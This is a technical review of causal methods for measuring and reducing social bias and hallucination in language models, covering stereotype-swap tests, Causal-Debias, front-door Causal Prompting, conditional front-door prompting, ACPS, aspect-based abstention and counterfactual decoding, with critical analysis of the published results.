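All seven models hallucinated most often on anti-stereotype texts and least often on pro-stereotype ones. Five had hallucination rates above 12% on anti-stereotype texts. GPT-4o-mini stayed below 6% on every version, while the small Llama 3.2 exceeded 20%.

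To test whether such differences could be chance, Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test. Let b be the number of passages with an ICE of 1 and c the number with an ICE of −1. If the bias state had no effect, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The Unified Causal Significance (UCS) is this number with a sign for the direction. The published values have the opposite sign from the one the formula for the ICE implies. In the table below, which averages over the five social attributes, a positive number means more hallucination on the second version named.

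| Model | Neutral → anti | Neutral → pro | Pro → anti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 42.6 | −20.2 | 21.5 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | −24.1 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 | 17.1 | −26.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44.0 | −14.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 45.3 | −6.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | −7.4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | −8.8 | 14.8 |

Anti-stereotype texts caused significantly more hallucination than neutral texts in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and attribute, and significantly more than pro-stereotype texts in 32. Two of the three exceptions to the second result were GPT-4o-mini on age and gender, where the values were close to zero.

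The evidence that pro-stereotype texts reduce hallucination is weaker. Zhang and colleagues count 19 significant cases out of 35. By the threshold of 3.84, their published values give 18 significant reductions and two significant increases. The increases were for gender in GPT-4o-mini and disability in Llama 3.2.

The UCS measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the effect's size. If a model fails only on the anti-stereotype version of 30 passages in 1,000 and only on the pro-stereotype version of 10, the statistic is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10. With ten times as many passages and the same proportions, it is 100, yet the effect is 2 percentage points in both cases. GPT-4o-mini has the second-highest value in the first column, but its error rate stays below 6%, so the overall effect must be smaller than 6 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore need the differences in error rates,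 rather than the UCS, to support their conclusion that the effect does not depend on a model's general performance. Passages built from the same template also tend to produce similar errors. The test treats them as independent, which may inflate the values.

Zhang and colleagues call an error an unfairness hallucination when the model chooses the person with the opposite social attribute, and a common hallucination when it chooses a bystander. Only unfairness hallucinations depended significantly on the bias state. The models were also more confident in these errors than in common hallucinations, and almost as confident as in correct answers, much as they were with guesses based on surnames. Some of that confidence may not come from prejudice, though. The wrong neighbour takes part in the scene and the friend with the guitar does not, so a model that simply confused the participants would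 also be more confident in choosing the neighbour than the friend.

### What else an edit changes

Swapping two descriptions changes little else in a text. The pro- and anti-stereotype versions can contain exactly the same words, so their length and word frequencies stay the same. The neutral version is less well controlled because it gives both neighbours the same description, which makes them harder to tell apart and removes the other description entirely. The comparison of pro- and anti-stereotype texts is therefore the best evidence in the study.

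Even a perfect exchange changes how usual the passage is. Training texts may seldom describe a person with PTSD calming someone else, and models may make more mistakes about any unusual scene. A useful control would be an equally surprising passage without a social stereotype, such as one where a plumber bakes the bread and a baker repairs the pipe. If errors rose just as much, the edit would still have caused the errors, but the explanation would be a general reliance on typical combinations, with social bias as one instance of it.

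Some passages may also leave too much room for prior beliefs. The one about the neighbours says that Person A has to prevent an outburst, not that one happened. When the text only hints at the answer, it is more reasonable for a model to rely on what it has learned elsewhere. Filling the gap with a prejudice is objectionable, but it is a different failure from contradicting what the text plainly states.

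### Names of politicians, countries and companies

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tries to remove this ambiguity by using sentences whose correct answer is the same whatever name they contain. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" indicates a conflict of interest for any politician X. The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, using 16 models and three languages and producing about 1.9 billion data points. Changing only the name shifted the predictions. The models favoured left-wing over right-wing politicians and Western countries over those of the Global South. Instruction tuning reduced the bias, but larger models showed more of it.

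Elbouanani and colleagues describe this as "prior-driven hallucination". The description fits whenever a name leads a model to choose a label that the sentence rules out. Their score covers more than that, because it uses the probabilities of all the labels, and a shift from 95% to 90% in the probability of the right label produces no false answer. For each sentence template, the score is

(score with this name − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names.

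Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the shift from the score. A model whose predictions barely move can score as high as one whose predictions move a lot if it favours the same names every time. A higher score for a larger model could therefore mean more consistent preferences rather than more wrong answers.

### Causal-Debias

The studies so far edit the model's input text. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) changes fine-tuning instead, treating demographic terms as non-causal factors. It responds to the problem that a model can regain stereotypes after they have been removed. An earlier method had reduced BERT's score from 0.35 to 0.14 on a test of gender associations, where 0 means no bias, but fine-tuning on film reviews raised it to 0.38.

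In their graph, a sentence X arises from causal factors C and non-causal factors N, and only C determines the correct label Y. When the label is sentiment, C might be words such as "good" or "bad" and N might be pronouns. If C and N correlate in the data, N also correlates spuriously with Y. The aim is a prediction that satisfies Y ⊥ N | C, so that the gender of the pronouns adds no information about the label once C is known.

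The method first swaps demographic words, turning "he hasn't lost his touch" into "she hasn't lost her touch". It then adds similar sentences from a collection of 183,060, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and film reviews. Fine-tuning minimises

L_prediction + τ L_invariant, with L_invariant = E_n(R) + Var_n(R),

where R is the error for demographic group n, E_n and Var_n are its mean and variance over the groups, and τ sets the weight of the invariance term. If the errors for masculine and feminine sentences are 0.2 and 0.4, L_invariant is 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31. If both are 0.3, it is 0.30. The variance thus penalises unequal errors directly, unlike the gradient penalty in IRMv1.

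Gender bias in the table is the average size of the association in SEAT. This test checks, for example, whether a network represents male terms as closer to careers and female terms as closer to family. Task scores are percentages, except for the grammar task, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model and task | Bias, ordinary fine-tuning | Bias, Causal-Debias | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Causal-Debias |
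|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.29 | 0.11 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| BERT, grammar | 0.18 | 0.11 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.37 | 0.15 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.41 | 0.09 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 0.41 | 0.17 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa, question answering | 0.48 | 0.06 | 92.8 | 92.9 |

The associations weakened in every case. BERT's task scores did not get worse, but RoBERTa's grammar score fell by 3.5 points. The method also reduced racial associations, from 0.30 to 0.11 for BERT on film reviews.

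It is less certain that the causal intervention is what reduced the bias. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, debiasing worsened most without the sentences from other sources. These sentences differ from their partners by more than a minimal edit. For example, the sentence about not losing one's touch is paired with "sachs is a guy with impressive intelligence and passion", which shares its positive tone but little else. This pair would fail the standard of precision that Zhang and colleagues set for interventions.

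The second objection applies here too, because the graph relies on the assumption that gender never affects the label. That is reasonable when the label is a film review's verdict, but Zhou and colleagues themselves note that pronouns can be causal factors in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word refers to. Developers therefore have to decide for each task which words the model should ignore.

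Causal-Debias reduces social bias, and there is little reason to call that bias hallucination, because representing "woman" as close to "family" is not a false statement. Wu and colleagues likewise discuss the method under biased token embeddings. Later causal work on social bias, such as *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), uses prompts, and other methods act through the reward model.

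An association causes hallucination when it leads a model to an answer that the text contradicts, as in the Bias Intervention Dataset. In evaluating Causal-Debias, Zhou and colleagues measured associations and overall task scores, but not how often such errors occurred. They caution that such bias tests can detect bias but can't prove its absence. One could fine-tune a model with and without Causal-Debias and compare its errors on pro- and anti-stereotype passages. A smaller gap with Causal-Debias would mean that weakening the associations had made the answers more faithful.

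## Using the chain of thought as a mediator to remove prompt bias

Averaging over similar names, or swapping "he" for "she", helps only if a developer already knows which words should not affect the answer. A model also learns many associations that nobody has listed. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies front-door adjustment with the model's chain of thought as the mediator, which does not require measuring the source of the bias.

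In one example, a merchant can buy either jewellery worth $5,000, which should rise by 2.5% in a month, or gadgets worth $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The jewellery gives the larger profit, $125, compared with $96 from the gadgets. In many samples the model calculated both profits correctly but then picked the gadgets because their total value would be higher. Of 40 sampled answers, 19 were $96 and 18 were $125. Self-consistency, the standard method of sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer, therefore gave $96, while Causal Prompting gave $125.

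### Deriving the adjustment

Let X be the prompt, which contains the question and some worked examples (demonstrations), R the reasoning text and A the answer. Let U be the influences on both X and A that are hidden. The graph's four arrows are U → X, U → A, X → R and R → A. Back-door adjustment would require the values of U, so Zhang and colleagues use R as the mediator, just as tar was the mediator between smoking and cancer.

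The only back-door path between X and R is X ← U → A ← R. The collider A blocks it, so P(r | do(X)) = P(r | X). Keeping only the samples that reached a particular answer would open the path and break this equality. The only back-door path between R and A is R ← X ← U → A. Holding X fixed blocks it, so P(A | do(r)) is an average over prompts x′. The front-door formula becomes

P(A | do(X)) = Σ_r P(r | X) Σ_x′ P(A | r, x′) P(x′).

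Ordinary prompting follows P(A | X) = Σ_r P(r | X) P(A | r, X), where the prompt X affects both the reasoning r and the step from r to the answer A. The adjustment still uses the reasoning produced from X, but averages the step from reasoning to answer over prompts in general.

### The algorithm

The method turns the two factors into two rounds of sampling:

1. Sample m = 40 reasoning texts for the question.
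2. Convert each text into an embedding with BERT and sort the embeddings into K = 8 clusters of similar texts.
3. Take the text nearest the centre of each cluster as its representative, r_k, and the cluster's share of the samples as P(r_k | X).
4. Search the training set for questions on which the model's wrong reasoning resembled r_k. Put one to three of them in a new prompt, each with its wrong and its corrected reasoning.
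5. Add the test question and r_k, and ask the model ten times to improve the reasoning and answer. The share of answers equal to A estimates P(A | do(r_k)).
6. Multiply each share by its cluster's share, add up the products for each answer and choose the highest total.

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune BERT so that paraphrases of the same reasoning receive similar embeddings.

As an example, suppose three clusters hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the samples, and their representatives lead to "yes" with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Then

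P(yes | do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.53.

"Yes" wins, although the largest cluster usually leads to "no".

The fourth step departs from the formula, whose inner sum requires many prompts with weights P(x′) that don't depend on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues borrow an approximation from earlier work on neural networks that replaces an average over many runs with one run on an average input. Text prompts can't be averaged, so the researchers use the retrieved demonstrations instead and keep the test question the same. The algorithm therefore runs one prompt for each reasoning text, chosen to suit that text.

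### Seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and the algebra part of MATH), two sets of questions that require linking several facts (HotpotQA and MuSiQue), and three language-understanding tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with self-consistency and then with Causal Prompting. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

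| Dataset | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.9 → 36.5 | 82.4 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 85.4 |
| MATH, algebra | 6.3 → 8.8 | 56.6 → 62.8 | 58.4 → 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.3 → 52.2 | 52.7 → 58.5 | 41.6 → 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 31.2 → 34.7 | 41.4 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 50.1 |
| Sentiment towards a product feature | 53.7 → 67.6 | 75.9 → 79.1 | 74.6 → 80.1 |
| Natural language inference | 33.6 → 50.8 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 66.9 → 71.9 |
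| Fact verification | 72.2 → 81.1 | 83.9 → 86.7 | 82.7 → 86.5 |

The improvement is consistent, but the choice of threshold favours the new method. The method adjusts a question only if the leading answer's share of the first 40 votes falls below a threshold, and the table uses the best threshold for each model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues list only training and test sets, so they may well have picked the thresholds by looking at test scores.

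Adjusting every question substantially lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the three language-understanding tasks. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the second round encourages the model to change answers that were already right, because the wrong and corrected reasoning in a demonstration usually have opposite labels.

### Altered tests

For the language-understanding tasks, the scores above combine ordinary test items with altered ones meant to expose shortcuts. An altered sentiment item might reverse the opinion of the feature being judged, or add opposite opinions of other features. Altered inference items contain irrelevant sentences, different numbers or antonyms. In the fact-verification test, new claim-evidence pairs express a contrary fact but keep the same label.

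| Task and model | Self-consistency, ordinary → altered | Causal Prompting, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama 3 | 80.6 → 73.5 | 79.8 → 78.7 |
| Sentiment, GPT-3.5 | 79.9 → 71.8 | 82.3 → 79.0 |
| Inference, Llama 3 | 76.2 → 57.2 | 76.7 → 58.6 |
| Inference, GPT-3.5 | 76.9 → 56.1 | 80.7 → 62.5 |
| Fact verification, Llama 3 | 93.4 → 79.1 | 95.4 → 82.3 |
| Fact verification, GPT-3.5 | 91.0 → 78.6 | 94.6 → 82.5 |

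If Causal Prompting removes the influence of shortcuts, accuracy should fall less between the ordinary and the altered items. It does on sentiment, where Llama 3 loses 1 point instead of 7. On inference and fact verification, the losses barely shrink, and for Llama 2 they grow, from 6.9 to 8.8 points on inference and from 8.4 to 11.9 on fact verification. On these two tasks, the method seems to make the models more accurate overall but not much less sensitive to the alterations.

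### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on Llama 3 with parts removed in turn. The last row of the table repeats the self-consistency scores for comparison.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH, algebra | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| Random demonstrations | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 86.6 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
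| Eight random reasoning texts, no clusters | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Equal weight for every cluster | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Self-consistency | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |

Random demonstrations follow the formula more closely than retrieved ones, because their choice doesn't depend on the reasoning text. But they do worse on every dataset, by almost 10 points on MATH, most likely because seeing a similar mistake with its correction helps the model fix its own, which is unrelated to adjusting for a confounder.

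The version without clusters draws eight texts at random from the 40 and weights them equally. This estimates the same sum over r as the clustered version, but with more noise. It gains 5.7 of the full method's 6.7 points over self-consistency on MuSiQue and 3.7 of its 5.8 on HotpotQA, so most of the improvement on those datasets comes from revising the reasoning with the help of corrected examples. On MATH it gains almost nothing, so nearly all of the improvement there comes from the clusters.

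In the merchant's question, replacing the samples with their clusters' representatives corrected the mistake before any adjustment took place. Only 18 of the 40 samples had concluded that the profit was $125, but six of the eight representatives did, and their clusters held 33 samples. BERT had grouped texts with similar wording but different conclusions. A weighted vote over the representatives would already have favoured $125 by 0.825 to 0.175, and the second round didn't change any cluster's preferred answer.

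In another published case, the model reads a passage about the Walton family in which John died in 2005 and Helen, the wife of Walmart's founder Sam Walton, died in 2007. It must name the husband of the family member who died after John. Causal Prompting chose correctly, giving "Sam Walton" 0.32, "John Walton" 0.29 and "John" 0.19. But "John Walton" and "John" are the same man, and their combined total is higher than Sam Walton's. The right answer won only because the vote counted two forms of the wrong one separately. Two cases are too few to establish how often such problems occur, but Zhang and colleagues chose them to illustrate the method.

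### Do the front-door conditions hold?

The first condition is that R carries the whole effect of X on A. But in the second round the model receives the question and demonstrations as well as the reasoning text, so the prompt can influence the answer directly. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a model's answer did not follow from its written reasoning. They use this research to motivate their search for a hidden cause, but it is also evidence against using the reasoning as a mediator.

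A direct influence of the prompt on the answer can cause a large error in the front-door estimate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all prompts contain a hint at a wrong answer, and that the hint raises the rate of that answer from 10% to 40% without changing the reasoning texts. The front-door formula then gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 25% for prompts with and without the hint, which implies that the hint has no effect, although its real effect is 30 percentage points. The average may still be useful, since it lowers the rate of the wrong answer from 40% to 25% on prompts with the hint. As with averaging over names, though, the result is a different predictor rather than an estimate of the prompt's effect.

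The other two conditions fail if U influences R, because the path X ← U → R then confounds the effect of the prompt on the reasoning, and the path R ← U → A stays open even when X is fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that they ignore the arrow U → R to simplify the graph. They justify this by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step, but they concede that the reasoning may have its own biases. Their published cases include an example, since the second step of one of the Walton texts contains the claim that Helen was John's wife.

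The meaning of the arrow from U to X is also unclear. For a trained model, it would have to describe how training texts arose or how people choose their questions. Zhang and colleagues instead define U as a latent concept, or implicit reasoning, that the model follows in place of its written reasoning. Such a state forms when the model reads the prompt, so the arrow should run from X to U. U would then be a second mediator that bypasses R, and the first condition would fail again.

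If the causal graph has no arrow into X, P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X), which self-consistency already estimates by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer most of the time, that wrong answer is the prompt's true causal effect. A developer who wants a different answer has to change the model or the prompt, as the second round does.

Researchers could test the first condition directly by giving the model only the reasoning text, without the question, and checking whether the distribution of answers stays the same. They could also place the same reasoning after different demonstrations. The published cases suggest that the reasoning's influence varies. When Zhang and colleagues supplied texts that concluded $96, the model repeated $96 in 18 of 20 attempts. When they supplied a Walton text that concluded "John", it answered "Sam Walton" in 4 of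 10 attempts and "John" in 3.

### Self-consistency at equal cost

In the main comparison, self-consistency uses 40 samples per question. For each question it adjusts, Causal Prompting uses 40 samples in its first round and another 80 in its second. The second-round prompts are also longer because they contain extra reasoning texts.

Zhang and colleagues address this by running self-consistency with up to 100 samples on Llama 3 and plotting accuracy against compute. They report that self-consistency levelled off while their method, Causal Prompting, kept improving and was more accurate for the same compute. Their other results support this only in part. Causal Prompting with 100 samples, 20 of them in the first round, outperformed self-consistency with 40 samples on GSM8K (84.6%), HotpotQA (56.8%) and MuSiQue (46.4%), but scored slightly lower on MATH (56.2% against 56.6%).

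*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gains when it compared Causal Prompting with self-consistency on four sets of questions with supporting documents. Causal Prompting scored higher by an average of 0.7 points with Llama 2, 1.6 with Llama 3 and 1.1 with GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting scored 51.1% and self-consistency 51.0%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured a gain of almost 17 points.

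A weak baseline probably explains much of that discrepancy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 answered only 2.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when its demonstrations contained no reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 41.2% for the same kind of prompt. A score as low as 2.1% suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. But Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune Causal Prompting carefully.

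The evidence therefore suggests some gain over majority voting, but the size of the gain is uncertain and little of it can clearly be attributed to front-door adjustment. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tokens and the same corrected examples. All of these experiments use small or old models, and a newer model trained to check its own reasoning at length might benefit less from a second round.

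### DeCoT and conditional front-door prompting

Documents in the prompt complicate the graph because they influence the reasoning too. DeCoT, which Junda Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses these documents as an instrumental variable, which must change the suspected cause (here, the reasoning) and affect the outcome (the answer) only through that cause. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, DeCoT alters the documents, estimates the average causal effect of the reasoning on the answer, and accepts reasoning whose effect is positive. It is doubtful that the documents affect the answer only through the reasoning, since a model can also read them while it writes the answer.

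Zhao and colleagues' own method, conditional front-door prompting, drops the requirement that nothing observed influences both the question and the reasoning. Their graph adds arrows from the documents, E, to the question (E → X) and to the reasoning (E → R). The first arrow fits a dataset whose questions were written from the documents, but in ordinary use a search system picks documents to fit the question, so the arrow runs the other way.

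Within this graph, the front-door calculation has to take place separately for each value of E:

P(A | do(X)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | X, e) Σ_x′ P(A | r, x′, e) P(x′ | e).

Zhao and colleagues then drop the sum over x′, reasoning that the question stays fixed and that they don't intervene on it. This leaves

Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | X, e) P(A | r, X, e) = Σ_e P(e) P(A | X, e).

The equality follows from the rules of probability and holds for any causal graph. The sum over x′ accounted for the hidden confounder U. Without that sum, the reasoning text cancels out and the formula becomes a back-door adjustment for the documents alone. The simplified version is therefore correct only if there is no hidden confounder, but the method was designed for cases where there is one.

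The procedure itself does something else again. A language model names the five entities in the documents that matter most to the question and invents a substitute for each. Every altered version of the documents contains four of the five substitutes, which makes five versions. The model writes new reasoning texts for each version. A representative r from the original documents then receives a score:

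Σ over versions of (share of new texts similar to r) × (share of those that reach a different answer) × (weight of the version).

If 60% of the new texts resemble r and 80% of those reach a different answer, a version contributes 0.48 times its weight. If the answer never changes, it contributes zero. The score is therefore high for reasoning that keeps its form while its conclusion changes with the documents. This is a sensible check for faithfulness hallucination, and changing the documents is a real intervention. But the score doesn't estimate the probability of any answer. Good reasoning would also score poorly whenever the right answer should stay the same after the substitution, as it might for a yes-or-no question.

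In one example, a question describes an actress by listing the rest of the cast of *Hairspray* and asks for her middle name. She is Kerry Marie Butler. Three of five samples from GPT-3.5 answered "Jaret", from the name of another member of the cast, Marissa Jaret Winokur, and two answered "Marie". Conditional front-door prompting chose "Marie". The averages over all four datasets, in percentages of exact matches, were:

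| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 20.6 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Causal Prompting | 21.3 | 37.9 | 46.3 |
| DeCoT | 21.4 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| Conditional front-door prompting | 23.3 | 40.6 | 48.4 |

The new method led on every dataset with every model, usually by a few points. It was also more robust to irrelevant text than self-consistency. When Zhao and colleagues added unrelated material to the documents of a science quiz, Llama 3's score fell from 63.1% to 62.3% with the new method and from 60.9% to 56.7% with self-consistency. DeCoT, which also alters the documents, lost only 0.6 points. The choice of entities matters a lot. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the least relevant entities instead of the most relevant ones, Llama 3's average exact-match score fell to 37.2%, less than a point above self-consistency. This result makes sense if the benefit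 comes from testing whether the model uses the relevant parts of the documents.

### Choosing an adjustment for each question

In *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to cover questions both with and without documents. A small classifier sends arithmetic questions to the standard front-door graph and questions that link several pieces of information to the conditional one. For common-sense questions and fact checking, the choice depends on whether documents are available. To save tokens, the model replaces the full chain of thought with a "sketch", such as a few equations or key terms joined by arrows.

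The method, called ACPS, samples nine sketches, sorts them into four clusters and requests three revised answers for each cluster, for a total of 21 outputs, compared with 120 for Causal Prompting. Each sketch is sampled at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), from 0 to 2, so the share of sketches in each cluster does not estimate P(r | X) at any single temperature.

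The two adjustments are also the same calculation. ACPS keeps the documents fixed, so their term multiplies every answer's score by the same number and cannot change which answer scores highest. Both versions therefore rank answers by cluster share times answer share. The choice of graph can affect the result only by changing what the prompt contains.

With GPT-3.5, ACPS scored higher than Causal Prompting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (84.5% against 74.0%), and on HotpotQA (61.3% against 57.1%). It scored lower on GSM8K (81.5% against 84.2%) and on common-sense questions (74.9% against 78.0%). Using full chains of thought in place of the shorter sketches raised its score from 48.3% to 53.0% on MATH and from 79.5% to 83.2% on fact verification.

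Several of the published figures are hard to trust. On MuSiQue, ACPS has an exact-match score of 77.0 but an F1 score of 67.2. F1 gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for overlapping words, so its average can't be lower than the exact-match average. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistency scored 30.8%, below the 38.1% for a single chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues measured 82.4% for self-consistency and 74.1% for a single chain with the previous Llama model of the same size. Comparisons with baselines this weak provide little evidence about whether ACPS beats a well-run majority vote.

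Li and colleagues also argue for causal prompting by citing an experiment in which subtle cues in the prompt produced plausible but wrong reasoning and lowered accuracy by up to 36%. But if such cues change the reasoning to fit an answer the model already favours, then U or the prompt affects the answer by a path that bypasses R, and the front-door conditions do not hold.

### Abstaining when perspectives disagree

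*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph to decide whether the model should answer at all, rather than to search for a better answer. One example is the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", which has no definite answer without more context. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel. When the prompt gives historical context, a model may recall real bell ringers instead. The model has relevant knowledge that the usual wording doesn't bring out, as with the African researcher whom "machine learning" overshadowed.

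Their method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, adds a variable V for the perspective, or aspect, from which the model considers the question. An aspect might be a discipline, a legal context or a period. The formula is

P(A | do(X), V) = Σ_r P(r | X, V) P(A | r, X, V).

This formula also omits the average over other questions, and its right-hand side equals P(A | X, V). It is valid only if the aspect removes all hidden confounding between question and answer. In practice, it describes what the model answers when someone asks X from perspective V, which is still worth measuring.

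Two copies of a language model first debate which aspects to use. One copy proposes aspects, the other criticises them, and they agree on a weight wᵢ for each. One criterion is that an aspect must precede the question, so that it can count as a cause. But the models propose aspects after reading the question, so in the actual computation the question influences the aspect.

For each aspect, the model then writes several reasoning texts and N answers. An answer's score, a, comes from the probability the model gave it. Nguyen and colleagues combine the scores with an estimator from medical statistics, augmented inverse probability weighting:

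τ = Σ_j p_j μ_j + (1/N) Σ_l (a_l − μ_l) / p_l.

Here p_j is the share of answers that used reasoning text j, and μ_j is their average score. In the second sum, μ_l and p_l are the values for the text that answer l used. In medicine, the estimator's advantage is that it still works when one of two separate models of the data is wrong. Here, though, μ and p both come from the same answers. The differences a_l − μ_l add up to zero for each reasoning text, so the second term is always zero and the first is the average score over all answers. For example, if two answers from one text score 0.6 and 0.8 and one from another text scores 0.3, then τ = ⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.57, the same as (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3. The method therefore treats the model's average confidence from that perspective as a causal effect.

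The decision depends on how much the answers from different aspects disagree. Each aspect contributes the embedding of its best answer, with weight αᵢ = wᵢτᵢ. The angle between that embedding and the weighted centre of them all is θᵢ, and the average disagreement is Σ αᵢθᵢ / Σ αᵢ. If two equally weighted aspects lead to answers with perpendicular embeddings, each lies 45° from the centre, so the average is 45°. If the answers are identical, it is 0°. If the average exceeds a chosen threshold, the model abstains and explains the conflict. If the centre is close to the embedding of phrases such as "I don't know", the model abstains for lack of knowledge. Otherwise, it combines the answers and mentions any minority view as a caveat.

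Nguyen and colleagues report the best results to date on four datasets, with no increase in needless refusals. The procedure can work without the causal graph, because answers that change with the perspective are a reasonable warning sign. It should catch errors in which one association hides another that the model also knows, as with Quasimodo. It seems less suited to catching a birthplace guessed from a surname, because if the model has never read about the person, every perspective may lead to the same wrong city, and the agreement would wrongly suggest that the model knows the answer.

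## Subtracting a counterfactual answer in dialogue and image description

Developers can compare a model's answers under different conditions to help decide whether to trust them, or to change an answer while the model is writing it. Counterfactual decoding runs the model twice for every token, once on the real input and once with an important part of it missing. It then subtracts the second set of scores from the first, which lowers the score of anything the model would have written without that part.

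*A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to chatbots that look up information before they reply. The retrieved text can be about the wrong subject or contain more than the reply needs, and either fault can lead to a false reply. Many earlier remedies tried to retrieve better text. Yu and colleagues don't change the retrieval, but use the conversation to filter what the model takes from the retrieved text.

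### Splitting the effect of a conversation

Their causal graph has four variables: the dialogue history D, the retrieved knowledge K, the context C that combines the two, and the response R. D has an arrow to K because the system searches for text that fits the conversation. D and K both have arrows to C, and C has an arrow to R. The conversation therefore affects the response along two paths, D → C → R and D → K → C → R, with K as a mediator on the longer one.

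Let R(d, k) be the model's output when it reads history d and passage k. Let d* be an empty history and k* the passage that the system would retrieve for it. Then

total effect = R(d, k) − R(d*, k*),

total direct effect = R(d, k) − R(d*, k),

pure indirect effect = R(d*, k) − R(d*, k*).

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, because R(d*, k) cancels. The direct effect comes from removing the history while keeping the passage. The indirect effect comes from changing the passage when there is no history.

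Suppose a user has been chatting about an actor and asks, "When was he born?" The retrieved passage is about one of his films and gives birth years for both the actor and the director. With made-up probabilities for the two years, treating each as a single token, the effects are:

| | Actor's year (correct) | Director's year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the history and its passage | 0.40 | 0.45 |
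| Probability without the history, same passage | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability without the history, with passage k* | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total effect | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Total direct effect | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The total effect is larger for the director's year, but almost all of it comes through the passage. The total direct effect is much larger for the actor's year. Yu and colleagues keep the total direct effect because they want replies that depend on the conversation and not on the retrieved text alone.

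The total effect can also be split using the pure direct effect, R(d, k*) − R(d*, k*). This also measures the influence of the history, but it uses the passage that the system would have retrieved without that history, which might not mention the actor. Yu and colleagues prefer the total direct effect because it includes the interaction between the history and the passage actually retrieved.

Measuring this effect requires no assumption about hidden confounders, because both runs are experiments on a fixed model. But a large effect doesn't mean the answer is true. If the user had earlier given a wrong birth year for the actor, the history would raise the probability of that year, and the subtraction would favour it.

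### A subtraction that fades

At each step, the method picks the token w with the highest value of

p(w | history, passage, reply so far) − λ p(w | passage, reply so far).

The second run keeps the user's latest message so that the model still produces something like a reply. The subtraction therefore measures only the effect of the earlier turns. On the first turn, there would be nothing to remove, so the two runs would be identical and every token would score zero at λ = 1.

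The weight λ follows the rule λ(i) = 0.3^(i−1), so it falls from 1 to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 over successive tokens. If the two birth years competed at different points in a reply, with the same probabilities each time, the scores would be:

| λ | Score of the actor's year | Score of the director's year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 | Actor's year |
| 0.3 | 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 | 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33 | Actor's year |
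| 0.09 | 0.40 − 0.009 = 0.391 | 0.45 − 0.036 = 0.414 | Director's year |

The choice changes when λ drops below 1/6. Writing p for the real probability and q for the counterfactual one, the score is

p − λq = (1 − λ)p + λ(p − q),

a mixture of the ordinary probability and the total direct effect. At λ = 1 it is the total direct effect alone. At λ = 0.09 it is 91% ordinary probability. Two steps later, λ is 0.0081, and the subtraction can overturn a lead of less than one percentage point at most.

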